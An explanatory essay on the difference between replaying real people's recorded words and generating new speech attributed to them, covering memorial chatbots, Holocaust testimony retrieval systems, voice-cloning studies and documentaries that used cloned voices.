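# Replaying authentic records versus generating new speech attributed to real people

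## The difference between replaying and inventing speech

An AI system can speak for a real person, living or dead, in several ways. It can play back audio or video that the person recorded. It can read the person's writing aloud in a synthetic voice, which is computer-made speech that imitates a specific person. It can also compose new sentences and attribute them to the person. These sentences, in text or audio, are usually called generated speech.

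Services for bereaved families already range from replaying a person's words to inventing new ones. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) describes a service at each end. HereAfter AI's customers narrate their life stories while alive, and relatives later question an avatar that only looks up those narrations. With Project December, a user types in some of a dead person's traits and snippets of their writing, and a large model generates an open-ended conversation from them. Both are memorial chatbots, which represent someone who has died. The same methods also work for living people. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes a hypothetical busy professional whose software copy answers her low-priority emails so well that her correspondents think she wrote the replies.

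Retrieval finds an existing passage or clip that fits a question, so a system that only retrieves can return only what is already in its archive. A language model instead writes new text. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) defines one as a program "that can be used to generate continuations of a given piece of text". Developers train it on a vast body of human writing, where it learns the statistics of which words tend to follow which, and it then samples from those statistics. Because of the sampling, the same question can get different answers.

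Voice cloning makes a synthetic voice from samples of someone's speech. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (Rini, 2020) describes an early version called VoCo, which researchers at Princeton and Adobe demonstrated in 2017. The user typed new words into the transcript of a recording, and the software produced them in the speaker's voice. Cloning doesn't supply the words. A language model can generate them as text, but designers can also use either technology alone, so it helps to judge the words and the voice separately.

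### Words, voice and commitment

In "Footing", an essay in *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divides the everyday idea of a "speaker" into three roles. The animator is the "sounding box", the body that produces the sound. The author chooses the sentiments and the words. The principal is the one whose position the words establish and who is committed to what is said. Goffman calls the three together the "production format" of an utterance.

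In ordinary conversation one person fills all three roles, but exceptions are common. Someone who reads a deposition aloud animates words she did not choose and may not believe. An interpreter at a political speech does the same. The politician may also be committed to words a speechwriter wrote.

Voice, words and commitment correspond to these roles, and any of them can be authentic while the others are not. For example, the family of Chris Pelkey, who died in a 2021 road-rage shooting, made an AI rendering of him that delivered a victim impact statement in an Arizona court, including the line "I believe in forgiveness". According to reports that Kozlovski and colleagues cite, his sister wrote the script, so the words were neither Pelkey's nor a language model's. Software was the animator and his sister the author, but the court heard the statement as Pelkey's own position.

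Commitment is the hardest of the three to establish. A living person can become the principal of a sentence she did not write by approving it, as politicians do every day, but a dead person cannot approve anything. She may have set up a system before her death, creating what Morris and Brubaker call a "first-party" ghost, but agreeing to a system is a much weaker commitment than endorsing each sentence it later produces.

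Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, offers a partial solution called proxy speech, in which law or convention assigns responsibility for a machine's utterances to a separate person or company. A family would then know whom to hold responsible for a hurtful remark attributed to their mother, but the remark still would not be her opinion.

### Five grades

Sorting systems by words, voice and commitment gives five grades, which run from replay to invention.

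| Grade | Words | Voice | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A recording played whole | The person's | The person's | The person's, on the occasion of speaking |
| 2. A recorded answer chosen by software | The person's | The person's | To the question originally asked |
| 3. Real words in a synthetic voice | The person's | Imitated | To the words as written, not to the delivery |
| 4. Real words edited or paraphrased in the first person | Partly the person's | Imitated, spliced or absent | Only where the edit keeps the sense |
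| 5. Generated speech | The model's | Imitated or absent | None, unless a living person approves the line |

Nickel calls a device that plays a whole recording a relatively pure medium, because it transmits a message that someone formulated independently of it. Software that chooses the clip adds something, even when all the audio is genuine, because it pairs the clip with a question the person never heard. HereAfter AI and Almaya, a service that sorts video recordings into themes, both work this way. In *Synthetic afterlives*, Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) recorded 20 of their own memories on each service and found that the AI organised and retrieved the material without generating any.

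The second grade also has a written counterpart. Kurzweil and Story describe "Fredbot" in *Chatbots of the dead*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil built it from the digitised letters, journals and lecture notes of his father Fredric, who died in 1970. It replies only in sentences Fredric wrote.

At the third grade, the software keeps the original words but generates the delivery. A letter rarely shows where its writer would have paused or which word she would have stressed, so the software has to decide both.

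Even a small edit or paraphrase can do a lot of damage. In *Interactive Footing*, Goodwin (2007) analyses a story that a woman called Ann tells at dinner about her husband Don, who had asked friends, on a first visit to their new house, whether they picked the wallpaper or had to accept it. Ann laughs while quoting him, so quotation marks could not separate his remark from her comment on it. Don was sitting beside her and could protest afterwards that he had said it "so innocuously". Software that reworks a letter into a first-person reply also mixes its own contribution into the writer's words, but without laughter to mark where, and the writer is often no longer there to object.

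Nickel counted machine summarisers as mere media because they drew no inferences beyond their source texts. A language model's paraphrase should count as a mere medium only if it adds nothing to the original, and a listener without the original cannot check whether it has.

Generated speech can cover subjects that the archive does not. Morris and Brubaker include this ability in their definition. A user should be able to ask about current events that happened after the person's death and get an answer "in character". If the system presents such an answer as the person's exact words, that answer is a fabricated quotation.

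The degree of invention is better judged for each sentence than for a product as a whole. Kurzweil and Story imagine a builder who wants a chatbot of a grandfather to use only his real sentences but adds some generated text so that the conversation flows. A single reply could then combine a line from a wartime letter with an invented sentence that introduces it.

### One question put to five systems

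In a hypothetical example, a grandmother records 200 answers about her life and leaves a box of letters. She dies in 2021. Three years later her daughter divorces, and her grandchild Maya asks the system what Grandma thinks about it.

Two items in the archive come close. In recording 143 the grandmother answers "What was the hardest year of your marriage?" She talks for four minutes about 1968, when she and her husband barely spoke, and finishes, "We stayed, and I'm glad we stayed." The other is a 1974 letter to her sister, who was leaving her husband: "I was sorry to hear about you and Frank. I can't say I think it is right. But there is a bed here, and the children can have the back room."

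A grade 1 system shows Maya a list of the recordings. None is about her parents' divorce, so she learns that her grandmother left no recording about it. She chooses number 143 herself and listens to all of it. She now knows what her grandmother said about her own marriage, and that her grandmother was answering a different question.

At grade 2 the software matches Maya's question to the same recording and plays it as the reply. In that context, "I'm glad we stayed" sounds like a rebuke to Maya's mother, though the grandmother wasn't rebuking anyone. If the screen shows the original question above the clip, Maya can correct for this. Otherwise she may draw a false conclusion from genuine footage. A more cautious system would return no clip.

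The grade 3 system reads the 1974 letter aloud in the grandmother's cloned voice. Maya learns that her grandmother once disapproved of a divorce and offered a bed anyway, which is real evidence about her. She learns nothing about her grandmother from the tone, because the software supplied it and the letter doesn't show whether "I can't say I think it is right" was stern or rueful.

At grade 4, the system adapts the letter: "I was sorry to hear about your mum and dad. There is a bed here for you." Nearly every word comes from the box, but the disapproval is gone, the sympathy is now about something else, and the bed is in a house the family may have sold. Maya would probably conclude that her grandmother was on her side, though she has no good reason to without the original letter in front of her.

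The grade 5 system replies, "Oh, sweetheart. They both love you, and sometimes two good people are happier apart." The model has combined the style of the letters with what people generally write to a grandchild in this situation. Maya can infer that a grandmother who wrote like hers might say this. The reply could even be right, since people change their minds in 47 years. But the one passage in the archive about someone else's divorce suggests the opposite view, and Maya couldn't learn that from the reply.

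### What a recording can settle

The line between replay and invention matters because the two depend on different things. The philosopher Kendall Walton pointed out a similar dependence in photographs. *Photographs Are Not Transparent* disputes his further claim that we literally see our dead relatives in their pictures, but it explains that a photograph depends on the scene in front of the camera. If your ancestor had smiled instead of frowning, the picture would be different.

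The same test works on Maya's grandmother. If she had regretted staying in 1968 and told the recorder so, recording 143 would contain the regret. If she had come to accept divorce by 2021 but told no one, the generated reply would be the same, apart from random variation in sampling. A different model, however, might give a different reply even though nothing about the grandmother had changed. The reply Maya hears at grade 5 therefore depends on the model's estimate of her grandmother.

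That estimate does draw on the person, at least for style. When Kidd and Nieto McAvoy gave their emails to Seance AI, a service that runs on the language model GPT-4, the bot wrote formally, and when they gave it their WhatsApp messages, it used short sentences and emojis. The content was less reliable, and at times a system made up a memory. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy cite another scholar's observation that such artificial memory operates "through plausibility rather than provenance".

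Rini explains that people trust one another's reports partly because a recording might contradict them, as the June 1972 White House tape contradicted Richard Nixon's denials about Watergate. Rini calls this an epistemic backstop, and it works in families too. If an aunt insists that Grandma never had a bad year with Grandad, recording 143 shows that she is wrong, whereas a generated sentence with the same content would give nobody a reason to doubt her.

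Recordings can also mislead. Rini mentions a theory that the first shot in the Kennedy assassination came before Zapruder's camera was running, and that investigators went wrong by assuming his film covered the whole shooting. In memorial recordings, people leave things out on purpose. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy noticed themselves adjusting their tone according to which loved ones they imagined listening. A recorded answer therefore shows what a person chose to say for the record, and she may have left out some of what she thought.

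The grades also describe only how a line came about, and listeners may take it differently. Goodwin criticises Goffman for giving speakers a rich inner structure while treating hearers as simple points on a grid. A small experiment supports this criticism. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 people exchange typed messages with two simulations of someone they had lost, one speaking as the person and one speaking about the person in the third person. Participants often addressed the third-person version directly, as "grandma" or "grandpa". They also judged replies by whether the phrasing felt right and cared much less about the facts. One man lost faith in his simulated stepfather over a single greeting, although the biographical details were correct. Whether a reply feels right is a reasonable test of comfort, but it cannot distinguish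 what a person believed from what a good imitation would invent.

People who accept this distinction still disagree about how far a system should go from replaying speech toward inventing it. The strictest view allows only recorded answers, which retrieval can supply. A more permissive view allows a synthetic voice, produced by voice cloning, as long as the words are real. Others defend new speech for the bereaved, who may want a conversation more than a document. This requires a persona chatbot, a language model set up to speak as a particular person. The remaining view accepts the same chatbots as fiction or teaching, for audiences who know they are watching a performance. Kurzweil and Story hold a version of this view, and compare a chatbot of the dead to an improvising actor who has studied a character sketch.

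## The case for playing only recorded answers

Archives of Holocaust testimony are the main defenders of the strictest view, which allows only recorded answers. Their best-known system is Dimensions in Testimony, which the USC Shoah Foundation runs in museums and classrooms. A visitor asks an on-screen survivor a question aloud, and software picks one of the survivor's filmed answers and plays it. The Foundation has been filming survivors since 1994, and Gamber (2025), in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*, puts its collection at more than 55,000 oral histories.

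The Foundation promises interviewees and their families that it will take care "to not edit, alter, manipulate, or censor any response". Answers run in full, including the long pauses while a survivor gathers his thoughts.

### Why the archives refuse to generate

Testimony has authority because the speaker was there. A language model could write a convincing paragraph about hunger in a labour camp, but it would not be anyone's memory. The survivors who sat for these interviews also wanted to answer questions themselves, which they would not be doing if a model wrote the replies. In an interview that Gamber quotes, Sam Harris, whose sister hid him in a camp in Poland, said he took part so that people could question him a hundred years from now: "And by gosh, I give the answer."

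Survivors also fear forgery. Klaire Firestone, the daughter of the Auschwitz survivor Renee Firestone, says in The Forward's *I spoke to a Holocaust survivor's 3D hologram* that survivors and their children are "absolutely" concerned about people misusing their messages. An archive that generated even a few harmless lines would give Holocaust deniers a reason to question all the others. (Viewers also need a way to check that a file really comes from the archive, which is a matter for provenance records.)

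Other institutions follow the same rule. In January 2025 the Museum of Jewish Heritage in New York opened Survivor Stories, in which ten survivors answer visitors' questions. Mann Publications' *Museum of Jewish Heritage Launches New AI Installation and Web Resource* says the technology "does not interpret, imagine, manipulate or generate new or composite responses". Axios' *Holocaust museum adding Rwandan genocide to AI interactives* (2025) reports that the Illinois Holocaust Museum has extended the method to a survivor of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. Generating new speech can provoke fierce reactions. When Germany's Social Democrats used AI to make a woman persecuted by the Nazis speak, Ginsburg (2026) treated it as sacrilege in *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?*.

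The archives sometimes claim too much for the rule. USC Libraries' *Voices of Survival Platform Launched with Illinois Holocaust Museum* claims that taking replies directly from interviews ensures historical accuracy. It ensures only that the survivor said the words, and survivors can misremember like anyone else. The Foundation is more careful and offers survivors' experiences "as they remember them".

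### Recording the answers first

The approach works only if the people making the archive can guess what visitors will ask. *How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?* (Artstein, Leuski and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team did this for the first interviewee, Pinchas Gutter, who survived the Warsaw Ghetto and several camps. They listed 99 common questions with help from historians, trauma specialists and museum staff. Another 746 came from the audience, mostly students, at a commemoration in New Jersey. Gutter is not an actor and could not deliver scripted lines naturally, so interviewers asked him the questions over five days in March 2014. Some of the interviewers were children aged 8 to 12, because the team wanted answers addressed to young visitors.

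The team then looked for gaps in the recordings. About 120 people talked to Gutter's image on a screen while operators, often out of sight, picked the clips by hand. The recordings directly answered at least 58% of what these people said. Some basic questions had no direct answer, such as "Where do you live now?", which four people asked separately. Visitors also asked far more than the planners had expected about Gutter's children, work and present life. A second recording session in August 2014 filled the most important gaps.

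Traum, Jones and colleagues report in *New Dimensions in Testimony* that the team prepared prompts for more than 2,000 contributions. The contributions included short facts and opinions as well as stories, some of which Gutter told in several versions of varying detail. The team also needed non-answers, such as a request to repeat the question. These were hard to get naturally, so interviewers sometimes asked Gutter a question and told him not to answer it directly.

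Later interviewees have faced about 1,000 questions each. At the Sydney Jewish Museum, six survivors each spent a week in front of 23 cameras.

### From question to clip

In Traum and colleagues' system, the visitor holds down a button and speaks, and speech recognition turns the question into text. A classifier, a program trained on questions that people have paired with suitable answers, uses the words in the question to predict which words are likely to appear in the answer. It then ranks the clips by how closely they match that prediction.

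Predicting the answer's words helps because a good answer may share few words with the question. When a museum visitor asked Gutter what he would do if he met Hitler, the system played a clip that a search for "Hitler" would have missed. In it, Gutter gives a Yiddish phrase and translates it as "go and bury yourself".

In the last step, the system plays the best clip only if the classifier's confidence in it is above a threshold. Otherwise, it plays an "off-topic" reply, which asks the visitor to repeat the question or changes the subject.

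Suppose Maya's grandmother had recorded her 200 answers for a system like this, with the threshold at 0.50. The scores below are invented.

| Recorded answer | "What was the hardest part of being married?" | "What do you think about Mum and Dad's divorce?" |
|---|---|---|
| 143: the hardest year of her marriage | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| 12: her wedding day | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 88: advice for her grandchildren | 0.20 | 0.38 |

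When Maya asks about the hardest part of being married, recording 143 scores 0.82 and plays. If she asks again two turns later, she hears about the wedding day instead, because the system skips any clip played in the last four turns as long as another one clears the threshold.

When Maya asks about the divorce, the best score is only 0.46, so she gets an off-topic reply. If the threshold were 0.40, recording 143 would play, and "I'm glad we stayed" would sound like her grandmother's verdict on the divorce. If it were 0.90, the system would withhold recording 143 even when Maya asked the question it fits. During training, the software looks for the threshold that best balances playing wrong clips against withholding good ones. That balance is averaged over many questions, so the threshold can still be wrong for Maya's.

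The designers preferred no answer to a wrong answer. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction* (Traum, Georgila and colleagues, 2015), describes what happens when the system fails several times in a row. First Gutter asks the visitor to repeat the question, on the assumption that the speech recogniser made a mistake. Next he says he doesn't know, and then that he can't answer. On the fourth failure he suggests a new topic, and on the fifth he tells a story. Assuming a recognition error first was reasonable in 2015, when two of the speech recognisers the team tested transcribed "where is Lodz" as "where is lunch".

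### The 2015 results

By 2015 the collection held over 1,700 clips and contained a suitable answer to 95% of visitors' questions. The software returned an appropriate answer more than two thirds of the time, and most of its other replies were off-topic.

The companion evaluation measured the effect of a stricter threshold, using 400 test questions and a commercial speech recogniser. When the system gave off-topic replies to 20% of questions, it played a wrong clip for 16%. Raising the share of off-topic replies to 30% reduced wrong clips to about 11%, but it also reduced good direct answers from almost two thirds to just under 60%. For every hundred questions, the stricter setting prevented about five wrong clips and lost about five good answers. An archive that would rather disappoint visitors than mislead them should accept that trade.

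The team tested only questions that had a suitable clip, so the test did not measure how often the software would play a clip when it should have refused. Maya's question about the divorce has no suitable clip, and neither will many of the questions that visitors ask decades after the filming.

### Visible joins

Clips recorded on different days do not fit together smoothly. The team bought several identical outfits for Gutter and compared his posture with earlier footage, but his clothes still hung differently from day to day, and his mood changed too. Jumping from one clip to the next was distracting. The team could in principle have used 3D animation to adjust his posture, clothing and even facial expression, but chose a half-second dissolve, in which one clip fades into the next. Traum and colleagues acknowledge that a dissolve is more noticeable, but it makes clear where each answer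 ends and leaves every frame as the camera recorded it.

That is a good solution for the joins between answers, but it doesn't mark the join between the visitor's question and the answer that follows. Papier (2023), in *An Interactive Biography of the Survivor or a Survivor's Hologram?*, cites other scholars who argue that the interface keeps visitors from realising they are using an archive.

### What has changed since

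A newer USC platform, Interactive Interviews, chooses clips with an embedding model. An embedding model is closely related to a language model, but it turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and writes nothing. According to Bass Lab's *A Partnership with the USC Digital Repository*, the system converts every question and answer in the interview into numbers in advance, then converts the visitor's question and looks for the closest match. A visitor who asks for "an unforgettable experience you shared with your dad" can therefore reach an answer to a question about a favourite memory of a father, even though the key words differ.

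Even a chatbot's language model could choose the clips without breaking the archives' rule, if it could output only the number of an existing clip. The survivor's words would stay the same, and a more capable model would probably make fewer bad matches.

Interactive Interviews also uses a threshold, but its fallback reply is better. When no clip is close enough, the interviewee says something like "I wasn't asked that in my interview," which tells the visitor something true about the record. In 2015, Gutter often said "Can you just repeat that?", which suggests he didn't hear the question, even when no answer exists.

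Survivor Stories also changed the format by filming ten people for half a day each, where earlier projects had filmed one person for several days. Its makers asked the ten some shared questions and some individual ones. Several survivors can answer the same question, and the visitor can follow up with one of them or the whole group. Hearing one survivor describe Auschwitz and another describe hiding makes it harder to mistake a single recording for the whole history. The format also requires someone to decide which survivors answer.

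Shoah Foundation staff keep adjusting the matching long after filming. They review logs of visitors' questions and, where the software chose a poor answer, link the question to a better one by hand. This can continue after an interviewee's death. Visitors in Illinois were still getting answers from Aaron Elster's recordings eight years after he died, according to CBS News' *Holocaust survivor Aaron Elster still telling his story in death*, from September 2026. Under the promise not to alter a response, staff can't change an interviewee's words, but they can change which questions those words are used to answer.

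### Four memorial services compared

Families can also choose between retrieval and generation. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy compared HereAfter and Almaya, which retrieve recordings, with two generative services, Séance AI and You, Only Virtual. They used the walkthrough method, spending about two days on each service as ordinary users and noting what they had to provide and what they got back. On Séance AI, they posed as bereaved people contacting an invented person built from the researchers' own data. On the other three services, they posed as people preparing a record of themselves. They used their own messages and memories to avoid the risk of harming grieving people.

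The retrieval services were faithful but stiff. HereAfter let Kidd and Nieto McAvoy choose prompts and revise their recordings, but its preset categories limited how they could tell a story. Almaya's guide, Alma, fetched clips by category, which felt more like browsing an archive than talking to someone. They found the resulting memories "too flat, too rigid, too tame somehow".

The generative services went wrong in stranger ways. You, Only Virtual builds a "Versona" from a person's messages and voice recordings. One researcher described the person as funny, kind, energetic and driven, and the Versona kept repeating the description. It also switched between the first and third person, and the intended listener found one of the voices "too posh". Séance AI asked for the date and cause of death and then avoided discussing them. Although the person had supposedly drowned, its tone stayed upbeat,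 with plenty of emojis.

This is weak evidence about how well such services work. Both researchers doubted the technology from the start, and neither was grieving, so the sessions don't show how bereaved people react to generated speech. The sessions also date from autumn 2024, and newer models have probably fixed some of the repetition and the slips between "I" and "she".

Even so, the archives are less likely to mislead a family. Users can see that a retrieval service is stiff, and its stiffness leaves a family with less than they hoped for. The generative services sometimes made up memories, which could leave a family believing something false. Kidd and Nieto McAvoy recognised the false memories because they were about their own lives, but a grandchild often couldn't.

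### Real answers to the wrong question

A genuine clip can still mislead. In a 2015 museum session, a visitor asked Gutter, "Can you hear me OK?" and the reply was a clip of him saying, "I can see you and I can hear you." His words were unaltered, but they were false as a reply to that visitor because a recording can't see or hear anyone. Another clip from the same session is much safer because it includes the year he was speaking, so it stays accurate whenever it is played. Asked how old he was, Gutter said that he was born in 1932, that the year was now 2014, and that the visitor could work it out.

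Traum and colleagues report that in early trials, one student in Los Angeles said the survivor sometimes answered a different question from the one asked, although the answer was still interesting. Another student began asking less specific questions to get around the problem.

In Real Life's *Speaking for the Past*, Ben Lee, a computer scientist and the grandson of a survivor, objects to the whole arrangement. Lee argues that an algorithm that answers for a survivor interprets her in advance and denies her agency, as anyone does who speaks on another person's behalf. This claim is too broad, since a librarian who fetches a tape does not speak for the person on it. But a librarian would normally say what the tape was about, whereas Dimensions in Testimony plays the clip as a direct reply. As Papier points out, it replaces the interviewer's question with the visitor's.

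The team planned for this substitution. They wrote some prompts specifically to draw out good stories, because a good story can often answer a question that nobody asked in the interview. The threshold blocks many poor matches, staff correct others, and even most of the wrong clips in 2015 were on a related subject, but none of this helps a visitor spot a mismatch when it happens. Showing the original question and the filming date beside each clip would help. It would also make the exchange feel a little less like a conversation, but that seems a minor drawback for an archive whose case rests on accuracy.

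### Whose questions shape the record

Even a perfectly matched answer depends on what the interviewer asked. Scholars have long contrasted the Shoah Foundation's guided interviews with the more open-ended style of Yale's Fortunoff archive. Trainin, Keydar and Pinchevski (2026) tested this contrast with a computational analysis of more than 1,600 testimonies from the two collections. However much the older archives differ, Dimensions in Testimony depends on questions far more than a life story that the survivor tells from beginning to end does.

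The testimonies of Lee's grandmother show how much the setting matters. She testified at a German trial in 1965, taped her memories alone for her daughter in 1977, spoke to the Shoah Foundation in 1998, and talked to her teenage grandson in 2013. Lee describes these as four distinct testimonies, each given at a different age and for a different listener. A system that cut them into clips and mixed them would lose those distinctions.

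Visitors also change the order of the story and can easily skip parts of it. Interviewers traditionally followed a survivor's life in order, partly to take care of the person speaking. Renee Firestone's interviewers started with her life before the war so that audiences would understand what she had lost. Gamber asked her recording more than a hundred questions and later noticed that the questions had gone straight to the camps and the fate of her family.

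Stephen Smith, who led the Foundation and conducted most of Gutter's interview, partly answers this. He argues, as Papier reports, that survivors already took questions after their talks and that the project preserves this exchange. The questions came largely from the public, including children, so they reflect more than the interests of a few historians. The Foundation does not present the system as a substitute for meeting a survivor, and its full-length testimonies remain available to anyone who wants to hear a survivor's life story in order.

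This addresses the complaint about interactivity better than the one about content. A survivor who gives a talk chooses what to say before anyone asks a question. Dimensions in Testimony may leave out something that mattered to the survivor because neither the public nor the interviewer thought to ask about it.

### What the rule costs

A system that only plays recorded answers cannot keep up with events. When the Forward's reporter asked Renee Firestone's recording about Black Lives Matter, it replied that this was a good question but added, "I was never asked that question." Gutter's statements about his present life describe 2014, and Artstein and colleagues accept that future visitors will have to understand them that way.

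Firestone's recording could not be updated, but it could still play answers that she might have struggled to give herself by the time the article appeared. She was still alive at 97, but she was resting and could not come to the phone. Her daughter said that she had been "way clearer" five years earlier, when the Foundation filmed her.

Much of the burden falls on the survivors, because the system can only give answers that somebody has recorded. Harris described spending five or six hours a day reliving what he was asked about, and changing his sweat-soaked T-shirt at every break. Elster called his week of filming gruelling. The first set of interviews also cost $2.5 million, according to Gamber, although the equipment later became simpler. The Foundation says in its FAQ that it has no capacity to record more people for the project. A generative system could work from existing testimony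 and spare survivors most of this. Those who took part knew how hard it was, and Firestone still said that "the outcome is rewarding".

The rule allows nothing for people who made no recordings. Most of the dead never answered questions about their lives on camera, but many left letters, diaries or speeches. Under the strictest view, Maya can read her grandmother's 1974 letter on the page, but no system may read it to her in her grandmother's voice.

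## The case for real words in a synthetic voice

Defenders of the synthetic voice would let Maya hear the 1974 letter. They accept cloning if the words are the person's own and the makers tell the audience that software produces the voice. This keeps much of what the archives want to protect, because nobody invents an opinion for the grandmother. It also helps people who wrote a lot but recorded little.

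### How cloning works

Cloning starts with recordings of the person, preferably speaking alone and without background noise. A neural network trained on many speakers turns the recordings into a list of numbers describing the voice. Two clips of the same person should get similar lists, even if the words differ. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used lists of 192 numbers only to find a sound-alike for each speaker in their study. A cloning system can use the same kind of list to steer the speech it generates.

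Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two lists of numbers. It multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score runs from -1 to 1. In an invented example with only two numbers per list, one clip of the grandmother might be (3, 4) and another (4, 3). Both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. A stranger's clip at (4, -3) would score 0 against the first clip. In Barrington and colleagues' data, each speaker's closest match among the other speakers scored 0.6 on average.

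In text-to-speech, another network generates audio from the written words and the description of the voice. It also has to set the pauses, pitch and stress, which it bases on patterns in the speech it was trained on. Some newer systems work directly from a sample of the person's speech instead of a separate description, but they still have to set the delivery.

In speech-to-speech conversion, a person performs the line, and the software changes the sound of the voice while keeping the reader's timing and emphasis. If Maya's aunt reads the letter sternly, the grandmother's voice comes out stern.

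The amount of audio needed to clone a voice has fallen quickly. For *Roadrunner*, a 2021 documentary about the chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain, the director Morgan Neville gave a software company about a dozen hours of recordings, according to *Anthony Bourdain Doc Uses Artificial Intelligence to Recreate Voice*. That year, the voice company Resemble AI could already start a clone from 50 sentences (*AI deepfakes of Anthony Bourdain’s voice are only a taste*, Los Angeles Times, 2021). For a Netflix series about Andy Warhol, Resemble AI (2022) used 3 minutes and 12 seconds of the artist's speech. Barrington and colleagues needed only two short recordings per speaker, using ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose instant cloning starts at $5 a month.

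An old voicemail may be enough to clone the voice of someone who has died. But a message about picking up the dry cleaning contains very little information about how that person sounded when upset.

### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington and colleagues tested their clones on 604 people in two tasks. In the first, listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some of the voices might be synthetic. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different but similar real speakers, the typical listener answered "same" on only 11% of trials, so listeners weren't simply giving that answer every time.

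In the second task, listeners knew that some clips were AI-generated and judged the clips one at a time. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Longer clips were easier to judge. Most clips lasted only a few seconds, so a feature-length narration would give an audience more speech to judge.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made 40 voice clones, each from about four minutes of speech, and found that the clones could sound as real as human voices. The researchers regenerated clips with obvious faults, as a careful film-maker would. They also cut breaths and other noises from the human recordings, which may have removed some of the cues listeners normally rely on.

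Results from other studies vary. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that put average accuracy for audio at 62%, though from only eight results, and a study of more than 1,200 people that found 73%. Some of the variation comes from differences between the fakes. Early synthetic voices had a robotic timbre and unnatural rhythm, as *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) explains, and listeners could often pick them out. Most of the published tests also used older software than a film-maker could buy today.

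There is some evidence that knowing a speaker does not help listeners detect a clone of that person's voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew and judged it correctly in only 37% of cases. The same review reports the lowest accuracy of all, 16%, for clips that mixed real and synthetic speech. A documentary that adds a few cloned lines to a famous person's genuine recordings uses a familiar voice and also mixes real and synthetic speech.

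Listeners have also become worse at recognising real speech. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compared new tests with a study from 2021. Accuracy on fake audio barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine audio fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, so participants now took more than a third of the real recordings for fakes. This is a problem for the testimony archives, which never clone anyone but depend on people believing their recordings. It also means a film-maker who wants the audience to know which lines are synthetic has to tell them.

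### Three productions

| Production | Source of the words | Permission | What the makers told the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roadrunner* (2021) | Bourdain's writing, including a private email | Disputed | Nothing in the film |
| *The Andy Warhol Diaries* (2022) | Warhol's diaries | The Andy Warhol Foundation | A notice a few minutes into the series |
| Agatha Christie's BBC Maestro course (2025) | A script by scholars, based on her writing and interviews | Her family and estate | AI helped create her face and voice |

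*Roadrunner* has three cloned lines, totaling 45 seconds. In one scene, Bourdain's friend, the artist David Choe, begins to read aloud an email from Bourdain. Choe's voice then fades into Bourdain's, which continues, "You are successful, and I am successful, and I'm wondering: Are you happy?" The clone came to light only because Rosner, a journalist, asked Neville how he had found a recording of Bourdain reading his own email. In *The Ethics of a Deepfake Anthony Bourdain Voice*, Rosner (2021) describes being equally surprised by the clone and by Neville's choice not to disclose it.

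Limbong reports in *Artificial Intelligence Brought Anthony Bourdain's Voice Back To Life. Should It Have?* that Neville wanted the cloned lines to blend in with the real recordings so that audiences would never know the difference. Neville had also considered using the synthetic voice to narrate the entire film, according to Quartz's *The Anthony Bourdain documentary and the ethics of audio deepfakes*.

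The dispute over permission looks more like a misunderstanding. Neville said he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor. Ottavia Busia, who was separated from Bourdain, replied publicly that she was "certainly" not the one who had said Bourdain would have been cool with it. But she told Rosner that she remembered the idea coming up in an early conversation and believed Neville thought he had everyone's blessing. A signed agreement describing the actual lines would have prevented most of the dispute.

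The trade site NAB Amplify reports that the row prompted the Warhol series' on-screen notice, which states that the makers created the voice with the Foundation's permission. The director, Andrew Rossi, also argued that a clone suited an artist who had spoken of his desire "to be a machine". Few other people have left a remark that would support this argument. According to Primetimer's *Ryan Murphy's The Andy Warhol Diaries Netflix trailer*, the actor Bill Irwin recorded the lines, and the makers combined his performance with the text-to-speech voice.

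Christie's family had the most control. Pickard (2025) reports in *AI Agatha* that the family signed off on every stage, and that her great-grandson James Prichard, who runs her estate, gave his father a veto because his father had known Christie better than anyone else alive. The actor Vivien Keene performed the script to camera. The software company Respeecher then altered her voice, and visual effects artists altered her face. Where there was no recording of Christie making a particular sound, the team merged her voice with Keene's, creating what Keene called "a mishmash of me and Agatha."

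Disclosure of AI use in the Christie course was good but uneven. A paying viewer, writing in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Dispensed with a Matronly Air* (2025), thought BBC Maestro had made it clear that the images and voice were artificial. However, the estate's course page, *Agatha Christie on Writing*, credits "the latest audio and visual enhancement technology" where the BBC's announcement says "AI-enhanced technology". Someone who bought the course after reading only the estate's description might not realise that the images and voice were artificial.

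### How closely the scripts follow the writer

*Roadrunner* stays closest to its source. Rosner reports that Neville used the clone only for text that Bourdain had written. Neville chose which sentences to use, but documentary makers do that with genuine recordings too.

Warhol's diaries are less direct, because he spoke them before anyone wrote them down. According to Bustle, they began as phone calls to his collaborator Pat Hackett to keep track of business expenses. Hackett wrote up the calls and later edited the diaries for publication. Viewers therefore hear an imitation of Warhol's voice reading Hackett's account of what he said on the phone. The account is probably good, but its exact wording depends on her as well as on him.

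The makers of the Christie course claim more than they can support. eWeek quotes BBC Studios as saying, "All the words that Vivien speaks are Christie's." But Folta (2025), in *An unsettling AI Agatha Christie is here to teach you*, noticed that the recreated Christie says in the trailer, "This is my BBC Maestro course on writing," and doubted that Christie ever wrote that. She can't have written it, because she died in 1976 and the platform launched in 2020.

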